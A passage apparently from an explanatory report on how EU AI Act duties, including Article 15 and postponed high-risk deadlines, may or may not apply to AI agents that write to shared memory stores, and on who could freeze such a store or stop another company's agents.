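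Neither duty applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, Article 15 may not cover many loops in shared stores. Its wording concerns systems that continue to learn, and it is debatable whether an agent that saves notes while its model stays the same is learning in this sense. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk categories. Neither article gives one company the right to stop another's agents, so the owner of a shared store would need to set out in its terms of use who may freeze the store, how quickly users must stop their agents on request, and who pays for work lost to a false alarm.
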